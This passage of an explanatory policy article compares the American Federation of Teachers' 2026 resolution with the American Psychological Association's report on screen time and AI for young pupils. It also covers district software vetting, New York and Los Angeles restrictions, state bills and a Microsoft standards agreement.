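Nicole Barnes, the APA's lead psychologist for education, prefers standards to bans and time limits. She said that minutes alone don't show whether a child is solving a problem, reading deeply or passively watching. She also said that some tools have proved useful, particularly for pupils with disabilities and those learning English, and that a ban treats these tools the same as bad ones. She also thinks a ban lets districts avoid "the harder work of actually vetting" software. *Strict Screen-Time Limits?* (Prothero, 2026) reported in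 April that the American Academy of Pediatrics had already moved away from strict time limits. Both organizations now prefer to judge screens by how children use them.

The panel asks what technology replaces, and that question weakens the argument against time limits. Twenty minutes on a tablet takes 20 minutes from something else, however good the app is, so a time limit protects play and conversation, if crudely. Pedro says the panel sees particular tension between technology and sleep, social contact and direct experience for younger children. Play and talk are a large part of the kindergarten curriculum, so a teacher who asked what tablets replace might put them away most of the time.

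A bigger problem is that the United States has no central authority to vet what software companies promise its roughly 13,000 school districts. Christopher Saldaña, who studies education policy at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Parshall that districts can't afford to check these claims themselves and are "often at the mercy" of the sellers, whose industry took in $48 billion in 2024. Barnes wants states and districts to agree on standards and purchasing criteria. Utah's legislature had considered requiring independent verification but dropped the idea.

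In 2020 Barnes asked her son why he was playing a game instead of doing his homework, and learned that the game was his homework. She raised it with the principal, but the school kept the app. Most parents lack her expertise as a psychologist and are unlikely to do better by asking.

A defender of the union's rule could reply that good standards will take years and that a five-year-old loses little by waiting for them. This argument is reasonable when children have an attentive teacher and plenty of books. It's weaker when they would otherwise work alone on worksheets, or when they benefit from a particular tool but have no official diagnosis.

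The practical difference between the two positions depends on what schools do in the meantime. "If you're going to claim learning, you should prove it," Barnes told Chalkbeat, and Horvath takes a similar view of the burden of proof. A district that let kindergartners use only programs with independent evidence of lasting learning might have to drop most of its programs, including i-Ready, for which Horvath could find no randomized trial. Little would change if the district kept every program until someone proved it useless.

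| | AFT resolution, July 2026 | APA report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Youngest children covered | Prekindergarten | Age 5 |
| Classroom devices for young children | None, with exceptions | Allowed if they lead to learning |
| Grounds for using one | Disability or another compelling educational need | Independent evidence, and what the device replaces |
| AI that pupils use | None in elementary school | With caution, and with lessons in questioning its answers |
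| Parents | No formal role | Watch the app and ask the school for evidence |

The two also rely on different evidence. Weingarten cited Horvath's analysis of state test scores, while acknowledging, according to K-12 Dive, that "correlation is not causation." The psychologists relied on research into how children learn, which is more useful for explaining why a particular program might fail but can't establish the effects of a whole school day with devices.

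On AI, the union's position seems better suited to the early grades. The APA recommends that pupils question a chatbot's assumptions and compare its answers with other sources. A 15-year-old can do that, but most six-year-olds can't read the other sources. The APA panel itself raises concerns about young children trusting human-like AI and depending on it. Its advice to let pupils try a task before turning to AI would be easiest to follow in a kindergarten without AI.

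The APA suggests that parents watch an app for a minute. If the child spends more time dressing a character than solving problems, the app is probably not teaching much. This test may work for games, but a child's face is harder to interpret. In October, *Covid launched a new era of technology-led learning* (Wild, Faheid and Kirkos, 2026) reported that Yair Lev's second-grade daughter had gone silent midsentence, her eyes like a "zombie," while scrolling through a mathematics app on her school Chromebook. She also struggled with passwords and folders. She may have been overwhelmed, as her father thought, or just concentrating. Giving her a similar problem on paper afterwards would at least show whether she had learned any mathematics.

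### New York City and the state bills

The most prominent new restrictions after May came from school districts. Besides the limits it approved in June, Los Angeles banned AI tools on school-issued devices, Chalkbeat reports. The ban goes further than the AFT's plan, which would let older pupils use AI under supervision. Baltimore planned shared iPads for the early grades.

New York City, the country's largest school district, froze educational software in late August, two weeks before classes began, while officials decided what AI to allow, Parshall reports. They were under public pressure to keep AI out of schools for two years. In September the city adopted what Chalkbeat says might be the most restrictive AI policy in the country, and Langreo reports that it also restricted younger students' screen time at school. It is hard to know how much Weingarten's speech contributed to either city's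 decision. Los Angeles had voted in April to write its policy, and much of the pressure in New York was about AI.

Estimates of legislative activity vary widely because they count different things. In June, Culatta said from memory that there were 414 bills to limit technology in schools. Jones and Beam counted 12 states with proposals on screen time, AI or digital devices in schools, and Lamb mentioned at least five states considering a ban on device time for some pupils. One state can produce dozens of bills, and many never become law, so the number of bills indicates political interest but doesn't predict how many restrictions will pass.

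Teachers and school leaders have mixed views of educational technology. In Education Week's 2026 survey, teachers said it had a positive effect overall on engagement and mastery of skills, but a negative effect on pupils' social and emotional skills, well-being and behavior. The APA would discount the benefit to engagement, since engagement isn't learning. Trials of learning apps have rarely measured the harms that teachers reported.

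### The Microsoft agreement and the research consortium

In September AFT (2026) announced a "National AI Safety & Privacy Standard" with Microsoft and the United Federation of Teachers, New York City's teachers' union. AFT describes the standard's protections as legally enforceable. Weingarten had asked for such a standard in her seventh point, and Microsoft helps fund the AI academy. The agreement covers AI and data but not screen time.

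The independent research consortium in Weingarten's eighth point was still a proposal in July. The convention's delegates resolved to support creating one without industry money, but named no funder, host or starting date. They also listed what a tech tax should pay for, including public education, retraining, pensions, health care, affordable housing and climate measures, but research was not on the list. The union's policy therefore still doesn't specify who would pay for the consortium, a question Jones and Beam raised in June.
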